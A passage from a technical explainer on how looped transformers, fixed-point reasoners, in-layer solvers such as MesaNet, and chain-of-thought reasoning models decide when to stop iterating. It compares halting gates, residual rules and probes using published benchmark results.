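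The evidence from full-size language models is more limited. *UpLoop* (2026) fine-tunes a pretrained language model into a looped one with up to three iterations. Running it with a fourth raised its average benchmark score from 58.07 to 58.55, close to the 58.70 of a model trained with four. The gain was only about half a point, and a result from one extra iteration is weak evidence about the effect of ten. Each iteration also has its own learned gates, which scale what it adds to the state. The model had no gates for a fourth iteration, so the researchers reused those of the third.

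### Does it matter where the loop starts?

In 2022, Anil and colleagues proposed an explanation for why only some loops benefit from extra iterations. They call a network *path independent* if, given enough iterations, it settles into the same final state wherever it starts. In their experiments, path-independent networks did better on problems harder than those in training. Encouraging path independence improved performance on these harder problems and discouraging it reduced performance, so the link appears to be causal.

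The earlier worked example with (1, 2) and (2, 4), where the right answer is 6, shows what can go wrong without path independence. After one gradient step, the prediction is 3 and the label slots hold 1 and 2. Suppose a small error in the network then changes the prediction to 4. The later iterations depend only on the label slots, so they still add 3 in total, and the prediction ends up at 7. Once the label slots reach zero, any prediction is a fixed point, so the loop is not path independent and never corrects a mistake in its answer.

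By contrast, suppose a loop stores the weight W and rereads the original examples at every iteration. On this prompt, with a rate of 0.2, each iteration halves the distance between W and 2, whether that distance comes from the starting value or from an error along the way. The prediction therefore always approaches 6. The loop by Chen and colleagues works this way, because it changes only its running estimate and leaves the examples untouched. Input re-injection lets a trained block work this way but doesn't force it to.

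Path independence doesn't guarantee a correct answer, however. A loop that halves its state at every iteration approaches zero from any starting point, whatever the question was. Path independence also can't help when the correct state keeps changing. In the arrow-following task, the number of iterations is part of the question, and the correct answer after 17 iterations is one move further along than the answer after 16, so there is no final state to settle into.

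### Who chooses the number of iterations?

Looping removes the architecture's limit on the number of steps, but a plain looped transformer has no built-in rule for when to stop. It produces a state after every iteration, and nothing in these states indicates which one is the answer. The operator has to set the number of iterations, and the simplest options are to use the same number for every input or to make it depend on the input's length.

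Another option is to try several iteration counts on problems with known answers and keep the one that works best. This can locate an extrapolation window, but the result applies only to problems of similar difficulty. The block trained on four-point paths needs exactly six iterations for a path of 16 points, so someone who didn't know the path's length in advance wouldn't know when to stop.

In-context regression allows a better method, in which an operator computes the loss on the prompt's examples after every iteration and stops the loop once the loss is small enough. The operator's program and the transformer would together perform an open-ended search, but the program would test the objective outside the network. To stop the loop itself, the model would need a component such as the halting heads that Wu and colleagues describe.

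## Can a looped transformer tell when to stop?

When a model is in use, nobody has the right answer to check its output against, so a stopping rule has to rely on something the model computes along the way. Designers have tried a learned prediction, the change in the state from one iteration to the next, and a solver's distance from the minimum of its own objective. Each can end the loop earlier for some inputs than for others, but they test different things.

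### A learned gate

The oldest approach is to train a halting head, also called a gate. Alex Graves proposed Adaptive Computation Time for recurrent networks in 2016, and PonderNet followed in 2021. The Universal Transformer, an early looped model, used Graves's method to let different tokens take different numbers of iterations. Ouro, a family of looped language models from 2025, has a PonderNet-style gate and runs its block at most four times.

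*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* sets out how such a gate works. After iteration t, the gate reads the state and outputs eₜ, the probability of stopping there if the model has not stopped already. The probability of stopping at exactly iteration t is then

qₜ = eₜ × (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₜ₋₁)

and the last permitted iteration gets whatever probability remains. Together these numbers form the exit distribution. In use, the model doesn't draw a stopping point at random. It adds up q₁, q₂ and so on, and stops as soon as the total reaches a threshold chosen by the operator.

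| Iteration | Gate output | Exit probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.84 |
| 4 (the last permitted) | not used | 0.16 | 1 |

In this made-up run, the model stops after two iterations with a threshold of 0.5, after three with a threshold of 0.8, and only at the iteration cap with a threshold of 0.9.

The running total never falls, so a gate can end the loop without detecting any progress. Suppose the gate outputs 0.2 every time because its output doesn't depend on the state. If the cap is high enough, the loop stops at the eleventh iteration for every input, when the total passes 0.9.

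The gate and the rest of the network usually learn together, by minimizing

Σₜ qₜℓₜ + β · KL(q‖π)

where ℓₜ is the loss of the answer after iteration t. The second term is a penalty for exit distributions that differ from π, a distribution chosen by the designers, and β sets the size of the penalty. The gate can reduce the first term by shifting probability towards iterations with a low loss. It learns to do this on examples with known answers. In use, its output is an estimate, based on the state, of where the loss would be low, and nothing computes the loss itself.

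The gate's training target determines what it estimates. Ouro's gate had a second round of training, with the rest of the model frozen, on a signal based on how much another iteration improves the loss. A designer could also train a head to predict whether the current answer is correct, but that prediction could be wrong, especially on inputs unlike those in training.

### Simple rules against trained gates

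In the training loss above, the exit probabilities also weight each iteration's answer. If the gate gives iteration 5 a probability close to zero, a bad answer after that iteration barely raises the loss. So a gated model could perform badly because the gate picks the wrong iteration, or because the gate's weighting during training left the network with poor answers to pick from.

To separate these explanations, *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* trained small looped transformers on arithmetic modulo 23, with up to ten operations per expression. Each model had a block of four layers and could run it up to six times. Some models learned with a gate. The others had no gate, and their loss weights were fixed in advance and the same for every input, so they were given a confidence rule after training that stops the loop when the highest-scoring answer is far enough ahead of the runner-up.

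The table shows the average number of iterations each kind of model needed to reach a given accuracy, over three training runs. "Early" means the fixed weights, or the gate's target distribution π, favoured early iterations.

| Emphasis in training | Stopping rule | 95% accuracy | 98% accuracy | 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Confidence | 2.19 | 2.66 | not reached |
| Equal | Linear gate | 4.49 | 4.49 | not reached |
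| Equal | MLP gate | 4.30 | not reached | not reached |
| Early | Confidence | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Early | Linear gate | 2.80 | not reached | not reached |
| Early | MLP gate | 3.58 | not reached | not reached |

If anything, the comparison favoured the gates, because the researchers reported the best value of β for each gate but used a single confidence rule throughout.

The problem was mostly the states that the gated models produced. When the researchers froze a network trained with fixed weights and fitted a new gate to it, the gate found good stopping points. On a network trained together with a gate, a new gate did no better than the original. In a representative pair of models, the one without a gate answered 100.0% of test questions correctly after an average of 1.26 iterations. The one with a gate answered only 76.1% correctly even when it ran all six iterations, so stopping too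 early can't explain its errors.

The results on Ouro are much closer. The researchers couldn't retrain these models, so they only swapped the stopping rule. They tested two sizes, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, on six benchmarks, for twelve comparisons. The best simple rule was more accurate than the trained gate in five, less accurate in six, and tied in one. Its gains never exceeded 0.3 percentage points, while the gate's advantage reached 1.8. The simple rules used fewer iterations in seven of the twelve comparisons. But choosing the best of several simple rules for each comparison favors the simple rules.

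The arithmetic models are good evidence that training a gate jointly with the network can do harm, though Ouro shows that it doesn't always. Ouro's gate seems to add little to the information already in the model's predictions.

Confidence rules test how strongly the model favours one answer, so a confident mistake passes. Their thresholds also come from outside the model, because the researchers set them using separate problems with known answers.

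### Stopping when the state stops changing

The Fixed-Point Reasoning Model, or FPRM, which *Fixed-Point Reasoners* introduces, has no gate. It compares its current state z with f(z), the state that the block would produce next, and computes the residual

r = max|z − f(z)| / (max|f(z)| + ε)

Here "max" takes the largest entry, ignoring signs, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The loop stops when r falls below a tolerance. At the tolerance of 0.1 that the researchers used in their comparisons, the loop stops when no entry changes by more than about a tenth of the largest entry's size.

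Some loops never settle. In the earlier example with the inputs (2, 4) and (4, 8), each gradient step moved the weight W from 0 to 4 or back from 4 to 0, so a rule like this would never end the loop. FPRM deals with such cases by damping, which moves the state only part of the way:

new z = η · f(z) + (1 − η) · z

In the example, f(W) = 4 − W, so a step with η = 0.5 takes W to 2, the correct weight, from either side. Damping doesn't create or remove fixed points, because a mixture of z and f(z) equals z only if f(z) = z. It also can't make the residual artificially small, because the residual always uses the undamped proposal.

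A patience rule sets the amount of damping. If several iterations pass without a new lowest residual, the model multiplies η by a constant below 1. The researchers prove that a small enough η makes the state converge if it starts near a fixed point and the undamped loop oscillates or spirals around that point. If the state moves steadily away from the point, damping only slows it down. The loop can also end because η has become too small to be useful, in which case the state may not have settled.

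If the loop runs gradient descent, its state stops changing only where the gradient is zero, so FPRM's test is close to the small-gradient rule in Lall and Boyd's lecture. But there is no known loss that a trained block's updates reduce, and its fixed points need not be minima of any function.

Even with gradient descent, a state that moves slowly can look as if it has settled. This can happen with the earlier prompt that has a steep and a flat direction, where both weights should end up at 2, if the state is just the pair of weights.

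| Gradient steps taken | First weight | Second weight | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the loop stops after three steps, although the second weight has moved only 1.5% of the way to its correct value. For the test input (0, 3), the prediction is 0.09, but the right answer is 6.

### Do harder problems get more iterations?

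The researchers compared FPRM with two other small looped models, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), on hard Sudoku puzzles, path-finding in mazes, and ARC-AGI-1. The ARC-AGI-1 puzzles require a model to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids.

| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 (two attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% |
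| TRM | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% |
| FPRM | 7 million | 94.2% | 87.0% | 47.5% |

The large lead on Sudoku may not be robust. In *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners*, Zela, Maranjyan and colleagues (2026) retrained FPRM and got 78.4% on Sudoku and 83.9% on the mazes. They used a different set of training puzzles, which may account for part of the gap.

FPRM does use more iterations on harder problems. On Sudoku, it runs longer when more cells are empty. The same pattern appears on the A5 shuffles, the harder version of the cups problem that Merrill and Sabharwal used to study depth. After training on lists of 32 shuffles, FPRM used steadily more iterations as the lists grew, and it was still 98.1% accurate on lists of 128.

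HRM and TRM both have halting heads, following Graves. But the published TRM doesn't use its trained head at inference and runs for the same number of iterations on every problem. The FPRM paper tested TRM with the head switched on, so that it stopped once its halting probability exceeded 0.5. On Sudoku, TRM then spent more iterations on harder puzzles, but it was less accurate and less efficient than FPRM.

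On the A5 shuffles, the researchers had to add a layer to TRM before it could handle longer lists well. With that layer, TRM reached 91.4% on lists of 128 shuffles without its halting head and only 65.3% with it. On a related task that allows all 120 permutations of five objects, the head reduced accuracy only slightly, but the model learned to vary the number of iterations in only a few training runs. In the others, it used its whole budget every time. FPRM's designers ran these comparisons, and a head tuned by TRM's own designers might do better. Still, tuning alone can't easily explain a drop of 26 points.

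Two variants from late 2026 change what must settle before the loop stops. In the spherical version by Zela and colleagues, every token's vector has length one, so an update changes only its direction. The loop stops when an update would turn no vector by more than about eight degrees. This model scored 96.6% on Sudoku and 87.9% on the mazes.

In *Looped Actor*, Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) adapt FPRM to choose actions in games and robot-control tasks. Their model stops when its probabilities for the next action barely change between iterations, so the stopping test uses the output rather than the hidden state. In the games it solved of Boxoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the model used more iterations when more pushes remained.

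Rusch and colleagues also prove that varying the number of steps from input to input can greatly reduce the average computation. They construct tasks with inputs of about n bits, most of them easy and a few hard. Any program that always gives the best action and takes the same number of steps on every input needs more than n² steps each time. A program that stops early on the easy inputs gives equally good actions, and its average number of steps grows only in proportion to n.

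### Settled on the wrong answer

A finished Sudoku grid is easy to check. Every row, column and box must contain each digit once, and the original clues must still be there. FPRM's stopping rule doesn't check these conditions. If a state encodes a wrong answer and the block leaves it unchanged, the rule stops the loop with that answer, and more iterations would not correct it.

Looped transformers often settle on a wrong answer. Zela and colleagues report that the spherical model met its stopping condition on 992 of 1,000 test mazes and got 87.9% of the 1,000 right. If both figures come from the same trained model, which is likely because they trained each model only once, it settled on a wrong answer for at least 113 mazes. The same calculation gives at least 111 for their rerun of FPRM, which settled on 950 mazes and got 83.9% of the 1,000 right.

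They also show that a model can converge more reliably while failing at its task. Before each iteration, the spherical model moves every token's state part of the way back towards its original input. The researchers took a model trained on Sudoku and varied the size of this step, where 1 would mean going all the way back. They turned damping off and started the loop from eight different states on each of 32 puzzles. At the trained setting, the loop reached a stable state for 91% of the puzzles. Above 0.7, it settled within a few steps, but the state it reached no longer solved the puzzle. Above 0.8, all eight runs ended in the same state on every puzzle. The model probably failed because each iteration erased most of what the previous ones had worked out.

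A model can also converge long after it has found the answer. On the mazes, the spherical model stopped after 108 iterations on average and FPRM after 130, although both models' accuracy had levelled off within 20 to 35. The arithmetic models trained with fixed weights show the same lag. For one of them, a rule based on changes in the hidden state used 5.80 of the six available iterations, while the confidence rule used 1.26 and was slightly more accurate.

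The rule is still useful because training makes settled states likely to be right. FPRM's training computes the loss on the current answer every few iterations until the loop stops, which rewards the block for reaching a good answer and keeping it. Some designs rely on this link more heavily. EqR, another small looped reasoner, runs from several random starting points and keeps the run with the lowest residual.

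The spherical model's states contain better evidence of success than its stopping rule uses. Zela and colleagues measured the angle between each token's final state and its original input on 512 Sudoku puzzles. For tokens holding the given clues, this angle was about 52 degrees on solved puzzles and about 65 degrees on unsolved ones, with almost no overlap. An operator could use it to flag probable failures without knowing the answers. However, this result comes from one model on one kind of puzzle, and the angle only correlates with failure, so it can't confirm that a grid is correct.

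### A solver inside each layer

A layer that fits a known loss can use a more informative residual. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model built from such layers. The model has an ordinary stack of layers, each with its own weights, so it isn't a looped transformer. The loop is inside each layer, where a solver replaces attention.

As in the earlier constructions, each token supplies an input and a label, now called a key k and a value v. The layer looks for the matrix Φ that best predicts the values from the keys, by minimizing

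L(Φ) = ½ Σᵢ ‖vᵢ − Φkᵢ‖² + ½ Tr(ΦΛΦᵀ)

The second term keeps the entries of Φ small, and Λ sets how strongly. (The full version also gives less weight to older tokens.) Let H be the sum of kᵢkᵢᵀ and G the sum of vᵢkᵢᵀ. The gradient of this loss is Φ(H + Λ) − G, so the best matrix Φ* solves the linear equation

Φ(H + Λ) = G

For any other Φ, the two sides differ by the residual, G − Φ(H + Λ), which equals the negative gradient of the regression loss. Because the loss is bowl-shaped with a single minimum, a small residual means that Φ is nearly optimal.

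MesaNet takes a shortcut that changes this slightly. The layer doesn't need all of Φ*, only its output Φ*q for the current token's query q. It therefore solves

(H + Λ)x = q

for a vector x and outputs Gx, which equals Φ*q once x is exact. Tumma, Loo and Rus (2026), in *Preconditioned DeltaNet*, describe this as applying the correction for curvature to the query instead of to the stored matrix. The residual is now r = q − (H + Λ)x. This is the negative gradient of a different bowl-shaped function, ½xᵀ(H + Λ)x − qᵀx, and not of the regression loss itself. It still gives the layer's remaining error directly, because

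Φ*q − Gx = Φ*r

The prompt with a steep and a flat direction shows how much stricter this test is. Suppose Λ is negligible and the query is (0, 3), so the right output is 6. The change-based rule stopped after three gradient steps with a prediction of 0.09. If MesaNet's solver had reached the same prediction, its residual would still be 98.5% as large as the query, so the solver would continue.

But none of H, Λ and q contains the values, so the solver takes the same number of steps whether the labels follow a perfect line or contradict one another. For the contradictory pair from the start, which labels the input 1 as both 2 and 4, it stops at a prediction of 3, and the loss stays at 0.5. A zero residual shows that no better linear fit exists, but the best fit can still be poor, and the open-ended program would reject this answer.

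### How many solver steps does MesaNet need?

MesaNet's solver uses the conjugate gradient method, which chooses each new direction so that the step doesn't undo earlier progress. The number of steps it needs grows roughly with the square root of the condition number.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained models with up to one billion parameters, using 30 solver steps at every position in every layer. When they ran the largest model with fewer steps, its predictions got worse, especially for tokens late in the text. Each layer runs several copies of the computation in parallel, called heads. In one or two heads per layer, the condition number grew as the text got longer, while in the rest it stayed low. This suggests that a uniform cut does the most harm to the heads and positions that need the most steps.

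When the solver could stop on its own at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the model performed as well as with 30 steps but took only about nine on average. Looser tolerances made the predictions worse by about the same amount early and late in the text. These results are direct evidence that the problems inside the network differ in difficulty and that a residual can be used to identify the hard ones. The layers that take one gradient step each have no way to identify them.

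Even with the tolerance, MesaNet needs more computation than simpler models of its type, which von Oswald and colleagues call its biggest shortcoming. According to Tumma and colleagues, the conjugate gradient method is also prone to numerical instability during training. Their alternative keeps only the diagonal of H, which makes the equation trivial to solve without a loop or stopping rule, but the result only approximates the exact solution.

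Solving each layer's regression problem well also doesn't guarantee good predictions from the whole network. The solver tests the objective of one head in one layer, and the network's success depends on what the following layers do with the result. Across six sets of text, the one-billion-parameter MesaNet predicted the next token about as well as a comparable transformer, but it averaged 41.8% on tests of recalling information from the prompt, compared with 52.3% for the transformer.

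### Where the rules come from

In all these systems, the designers wrote the stopping rule. Training adjusts some of the numbers the rule uses, such as a gate's weights, and it shapes the block, which affects the states FPRM settles into. But the designers chose to have FPRM compare successive states and MesaNet compute a residual, and either they or the operator set the thresholds. When FPRM's researchers changed the patience rule so that η shrank more slowly, the model ran longer and solved more puzzles.

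MesaNet comes closest to mesa-optimization. Training determines the keys, values and queries, which in turn determine the regression problems the layers solve. Von Oswald and colleagues themselves connect this to the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, and note that training discovers the objectives but not the optimizers. MesaNet shows that a language model containing an optimizer with its own stopping condition is practical at a billion parameters. It isn't evidence that ordinary training would produce either in a standard transformer.

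All of these loops also have a maximum number of steps. Ouro runs at most four iterations and the arithmetic models at most six. FPRM, its spherical variant and MesaNet's solver have step limits too. If a model reaches its limit before meeting its stopping rule, it uses the state it has, just as the five-step program halts with whatever error remains. In the maze tests by Zela and colleagues, FPRM reached its limit on 50 of 1,000 mazes and the spherical model on eight.

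## Does writing out steps make the search open-ended?

In the looped models above, designers added a stopping rule to the loop. A language model that writes out its reasoning doesn't need a separate rule, because one of the tokens it can write ends the reasoning. When it stops therefore depends on its trained weights, and training could in principle have produced a test of whether the problem is solved.

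### How the transcript closes the loop

A model produces each token of a chain of thought in one forward pass of fixed depth, but the number of passes can vary. The program that runs the model appends each token to the text, and the next pass takes the longer text as its input. The system that iterates is therefore the model together with its transcript. Deleting the transcript loses the progress, as He and colleagues found when they erased their models' running results.

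Layer 5 of a later pass can use what layer 4 of an earlier pass produced, but only the written token carries a result from the top layer back to the first. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, whereas a looped transformer passes its whole state back.

A transcript can contain a complete open-ended search. For example, a model looking for the smallest whole number whose square exceeds 2,000 could write that 44 squared is 1,936, which is too small, then that 45 squared is 2,025, which is enough, and stop. If it would have tried 46 had 45 failed, it stopped because 45 passed the test. But a model that always stops after two attempts could write the same text. To tell them apart, we need to know what the model would have written if 45 had failed.

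### Gradient descent, one written step at a time

Huang and colleagues, whose result on looped transformers came up earlier, mainly study a single-layer linear attention model that writes out gradient descent. Its prompt contains n examples of a linear rule with d weights, and it has to output the weights instead of a prediction for a new input.

Each example is one token holding an input xᵢ and its label yᵢ. A final token holds the current estimate of the weights, w, which starts at zero, and a constant 1. The layer can be set up as follows:

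- The score between the estimate and example i is w · xᵢ − yᵢ, the error of the current weights on that example.
- The value of example i is −ηxᵢ, where η is the learning rate.

The layer adds up the values weighted by the scores, divides by n and adds the result to the estimate:

new w = w − (η/n) Σᵢ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ

This is one gradient step. The model writes the new w as a token, and the next pass starts from that estimate. The earlier estimates remain in the transcript but get a score of zero, so each step depends only on the examples and the latest estimate.

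On the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) with a rate of 0.2, the model writes the weights 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and 1.9375. The five-layer network reached the same weights implicitly, but here one layer produces them in five passes, and a sixth pass would continue the sequence. Because the examples stay unchanged in the prompt, later steps also correct earlier errors, as in a loop that rereads its examples.

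Without intermediate steps, the best this layer can do is a single gradient step. Huang and colleagues prove this for inputs and hidden weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, and find that the best learning rate is

n / (n + d + 1)

The rate is below 1 because, with a finite set of examples, the loss curves more sharply in some directions than in others, and a longer step would overshoot in the sharpest ones. With ten weights and 20 examples, the best rate is 20/31, or about 0.65. By their formula, this step still leaves 11/31 of the initial loss, or about 35%.

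When the transformer writes out intermediate steps, the loss can fall below a power of 1/d. The conditions on the number of examples and the number of steps are similar to those for the looped transformer, and the learning rate must be between 0.1 and 1.

### What the model learned and what its designers chose

Training can find this solution. Huang and colleagues used gradient descent with a fixed learning rate to generate sequences of weight estimates. They trained the model to produce each estimate from the ones before it, and to produce the true weights after the last estimate.

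The convergence proof needs more assumptions than the construction does. It treats training as a continuous process on the average loss over all prompts. The irrelevant parts of the weight matrices start at zero, the two main parts must be aligned with each other, and one number stays fixed at −1. The learning rate of the imitated procedure must be between 0.1 and 0.9.

In use, the model reads its own estimates instead of correct ones, so small mistakes could accumulate. The researchers prove that they don't if the new inputs aren't too unevenly spread. For a learning rate of 0.4, the inputs' variance must stay below 5 and away from zero in every direction. At a variance of 5, a gradient step would overshoot the correct value by as much as the original error. Under these conditions, the model can also take more steps than it did in training.

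The experiments used ten weights, 20 examples and a rate of 0.4. They started from random weight matrices, so they also tested whether the proof's special starting point matters. After 750 updates, each on 1,000 prompts, the matrices had the predicted pattern. The best single step has a loss of about 1.77. With ten written steps, the loss came close to zero, and it kept falling as the number of steps rose to 40.

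This is strong evidence that training can teach a model to carry out an iterative algorithm through its own output, but the training data spelled out every step, so it isn't evidence that a model would discover the algorithm. The researchers also fixed the number of steps, both in training and in use. At each step the attention scores contain the current error on every example, but nothing in the model uses the size of these errors to end the sequence. If a designer added a component that squares and averages the errors and writes an end token once the result is below 0.01, the model and transcript would perform open-ended search in the full sense.

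The transcript also differs from ordinary text because each token is a list of exact numbers, which can carry much more information than each word a language model writes.

### How a language model ends its reasoning

Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. They usually put this text between an opening and a closing marker, and the answer follows. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, including the closing marker, and the program running the model picks one token.

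The tendency to stop is a matter of degree. *ThinkBrake* (2025) compares the probability of the marker that ends the reasoning with that of the most probable other token at the end of each sentence, and inserts the marker if the two are close enough. The method assumes that this gap narrows as productive reasoning ends.

The same mechanism could implement very different stopping rules. If a model gave the end marker a probability of 1% after every sentence, it would write 100 sentences on average, whatever the problem. Another model might keep the probability near zero until the transcript contained an answer it had checked.

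What a model learns about when to stop depends on its training. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 reasoning transcripts from one of Google's Gemini models to produce s1-32B. Their grader judged only 53.6% of the transcripts correct. The model therefore learned when to stop from examples that often ended in a wrong answer, and it could imitate those endings without checking whether its answer was right.

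Other models, such as DeepSeek-R1, were trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can verify. This tends to favour stopping after correct answers. However, the verifier is part of the training program, and the model can't access it when in use. If the reward doesn't penalise length, it also does little to encourage stopping promptly.

Further training can make a model stop much earlier. In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 4,882 tokens on one benchmark. A common reinforcement-learning method reduced this to 3,907, and a variant called SAGE-GRPO reduced it to 2,915. SAGE-GRPO also raised accuracy slightly, from 83.2% to 84.8%.

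Operators also set a maximum number of tokens, because a model may never write the closing marker. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) studies reasoning models after engineers have removed some of their weights to save computation. Some of these models fail to finish, even though their reasoning text and stopping mechanism remain largely intact. The paper's remedy is to insert the closing marker after a preset number of tokens and prompt for an answer. The limit is 16,384 tokens for the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and 8,192 for two other benchmarks. The paper also notes that the right limit is hard to choose because an operator doesn't normally know how difficult a question is.

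*‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026) reports that when a researcher inserts the end-of-reasoning marker, commonly ‹/think›, to stop a model early, the model sometimes continues to reason in the part meant for the answer. The continuation tends to be longer when the early stop has saved more tokens. Increasing the models' attention to the inserted marker reduced this continued reasoning across four models and five benchmarks. So the marker is text that a model has learned to respond to, unlike a halt instruction in an ordinary program.

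### Do models stop once they have the answer?

A program that tests candidates one by one stops at the first one that passes. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined whether reasoning models could do this, using six models from early 2025: QwQ-32B and five models trained on DeepSeek-R1's transcripts, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

They split each transcript at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often begin a new attempt. Another language model then extracted the intermediate answer from each piece and compared it with the correct one. The researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to predict whether each answer was right, using the vector in the original model's last layer at the end of the piece. In many cases, a linear probe was enough.

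One way to score a probe is by how often it rates a correct answer above an incorrect one, where guessing would score 50%. With the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, probing scored 82% on school maths, 84% on the harder MATH problems and 67% on logic puzzles. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it scored over 90% on AIME, but that test had only 104 intermediate answers from 25 problems. The probabilities were also mostly well calibrated, so about 80% of the answers given an 80% chance of being correct were correct.

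The information is partly available before the model has written an answer. For the Llama model on MATH, the probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through an attempt, compared with 79% at its peak. These accuracies are hard to interpret, though, because about 77% of the intermediate answers were correct. A probe that always predicted "correct" would do almost as well as this one did at its peak, so the ranking scores are better evidence.

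Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop the Llama model at the first answer it rated above a threshold:

| Stopping rule | Accuracy on MATH | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own stopping | 88.6% | none |
| Probe above 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Probe above 0.85 | 88.2% | about 24% |

Stopping after a fixed number of answers reached about 82.5% with a similar number of tokens, compared with 87.4% for the probe at a threshold of 0.8. The probe therefore relies on more than the typical length of a transcript.

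So the model often continued after its internal state already contained good evidence that the answer was right. This is evidence against a rule that stops at the first answer with a high probability of being correct. It doesn't rule out a stricter stopping rule, because a model may check an answer again before stopping, especially if training doesn't penalize extra tokens.

The signal's existence doesn't show that the model uses it either. The researchers trained the probe on labelled answers, and a probe can find information that has no effect on what the model writes. The signal also depends on the type of problem. A probe trained on school maths scored only 56% on logic puzzles, although one trained on the puzzles scored 77% on school maths. With the probe attached, the system has a stopping rule much like a halting head.

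Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, found stronger signs that reaching a solution doesn't end the search. They gave reasoning models puzzles whose solutions a simulator can check move by move. On easy puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. Double-checking would explain further work on the correct solution, but it doesn't easily explain exploring wrong ones.

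### Do models stop on answers that a check would reject?

*When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), citing 2025 work by Gandhi and colleagues among others, lists verifying outputs and correcting mistakes among the behaviours that appear in reasoning models' written steps. These checks work as a stopping test only if the model keeps reasoning when a check fails and doesn't stop without checking.

To test what happens when a model cannot stop where it otherwise would, Muennighoff and colleagues blocked s1-32B whenever it was about to write the closing marker, and could add a word such as "Wait" to the transcript. In one example, the model was about to stop after counting two r's in "raspberry". After "Wait", it counted again and found three, so it was able to detect its mistake but had been ready to stop before doing so.

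The effect is much smaller in the overall results. The table gives accuracy when the researchers blocked the marker twice. GPQA is a set of 198 PhD-level science questions.

| Text added | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker not blocked | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Nothing | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

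In the main result, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50% to 57% with more forced continuations. The test has only 30 problems, so that is two more correct answers, which could easily be chance. On GPQA, "Wait" added four correct answers out of 198. The gain levelled off after six forced continuations, and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

These numbers are weak evidence that the model usually stops too early, because looking again didn't help on most of the questions it got wrong. They do show that the model stops on many wrong answers, but that could happen with either an unreliable test or no test at all. A model that checks its algebra with the same misunderstanding that caused the mistake will accept its wrong answer.

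Another experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues suggests that the stopping point depends on how the reasoning is going. They sampled answers to the AIME questions repeatedly until the model produced one below a length limit. Accuracy was higher with tighter limits. In one example, the short transcript went straight to the right approach, while the longer one backtracked a lot. They suggest that short transcripts tend to come from attempts that were on track from the start. If so, the model writes more when an attempt runs into trouble, which a habit of writing a fixed number of sentences wouldn't explain. This is still a hypothesis, since they inspected only one question in detail.

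### What happens when no answer passes?

If nothing passes its test, an open-ended search continues until it reaches an external limit. The hardest puzzles used by Shojaee and colleagues can be used to check whether models behave this way. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini at two settings, DeepSeek-R1, and a smaller model trained on R1's transcripts, all from early 2025. The Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens per answer. They sampled each model 25 times at each puzzle size.

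One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of N disks to another peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote more reasoning. Near the size where their accuracy fell to almost zero, they began to write less, even though they had most of their token budget left. The drop in reasoning length was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

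That is hard to reconcile with a search that continues until a solution passes a test. The models had enough information to test their answers, because the prompt stated every rule and the required final position. When they failed, they often settled on an early wrong solution.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, attributes much of the apparent failure to the experiment's design. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because the boat was too small for six or more pairs of passengers. Some Tower of Hanoi solutions were also too long to write out in full. At ten tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, and the solution for 13 exceeds the 64,000-token limit.

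Lawsen also cites a model that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When he asked instead for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, models including Claude Opus 4 and o3, both from spring 2025, were highly accurate. He ran only a few trials, and the recursive program is well known, so the result shows that the models could state the method but not that they could carry it out.

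The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases in a revised version, along with Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The objection about the length limit is much weaker, because failures began at seven or eight disks, and eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens by Lawsen's estimate. The first wrong move typically came at around move 40. Lawsen grants that most models collapsed well before the limit, and suggests that they stop early because they misjudge how much room they have.

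This explanation supports the original study's conclusion about stopping. If a model stops because its answer is getting long, it is responding to length or compute use, not to whether the puzzle is solved.

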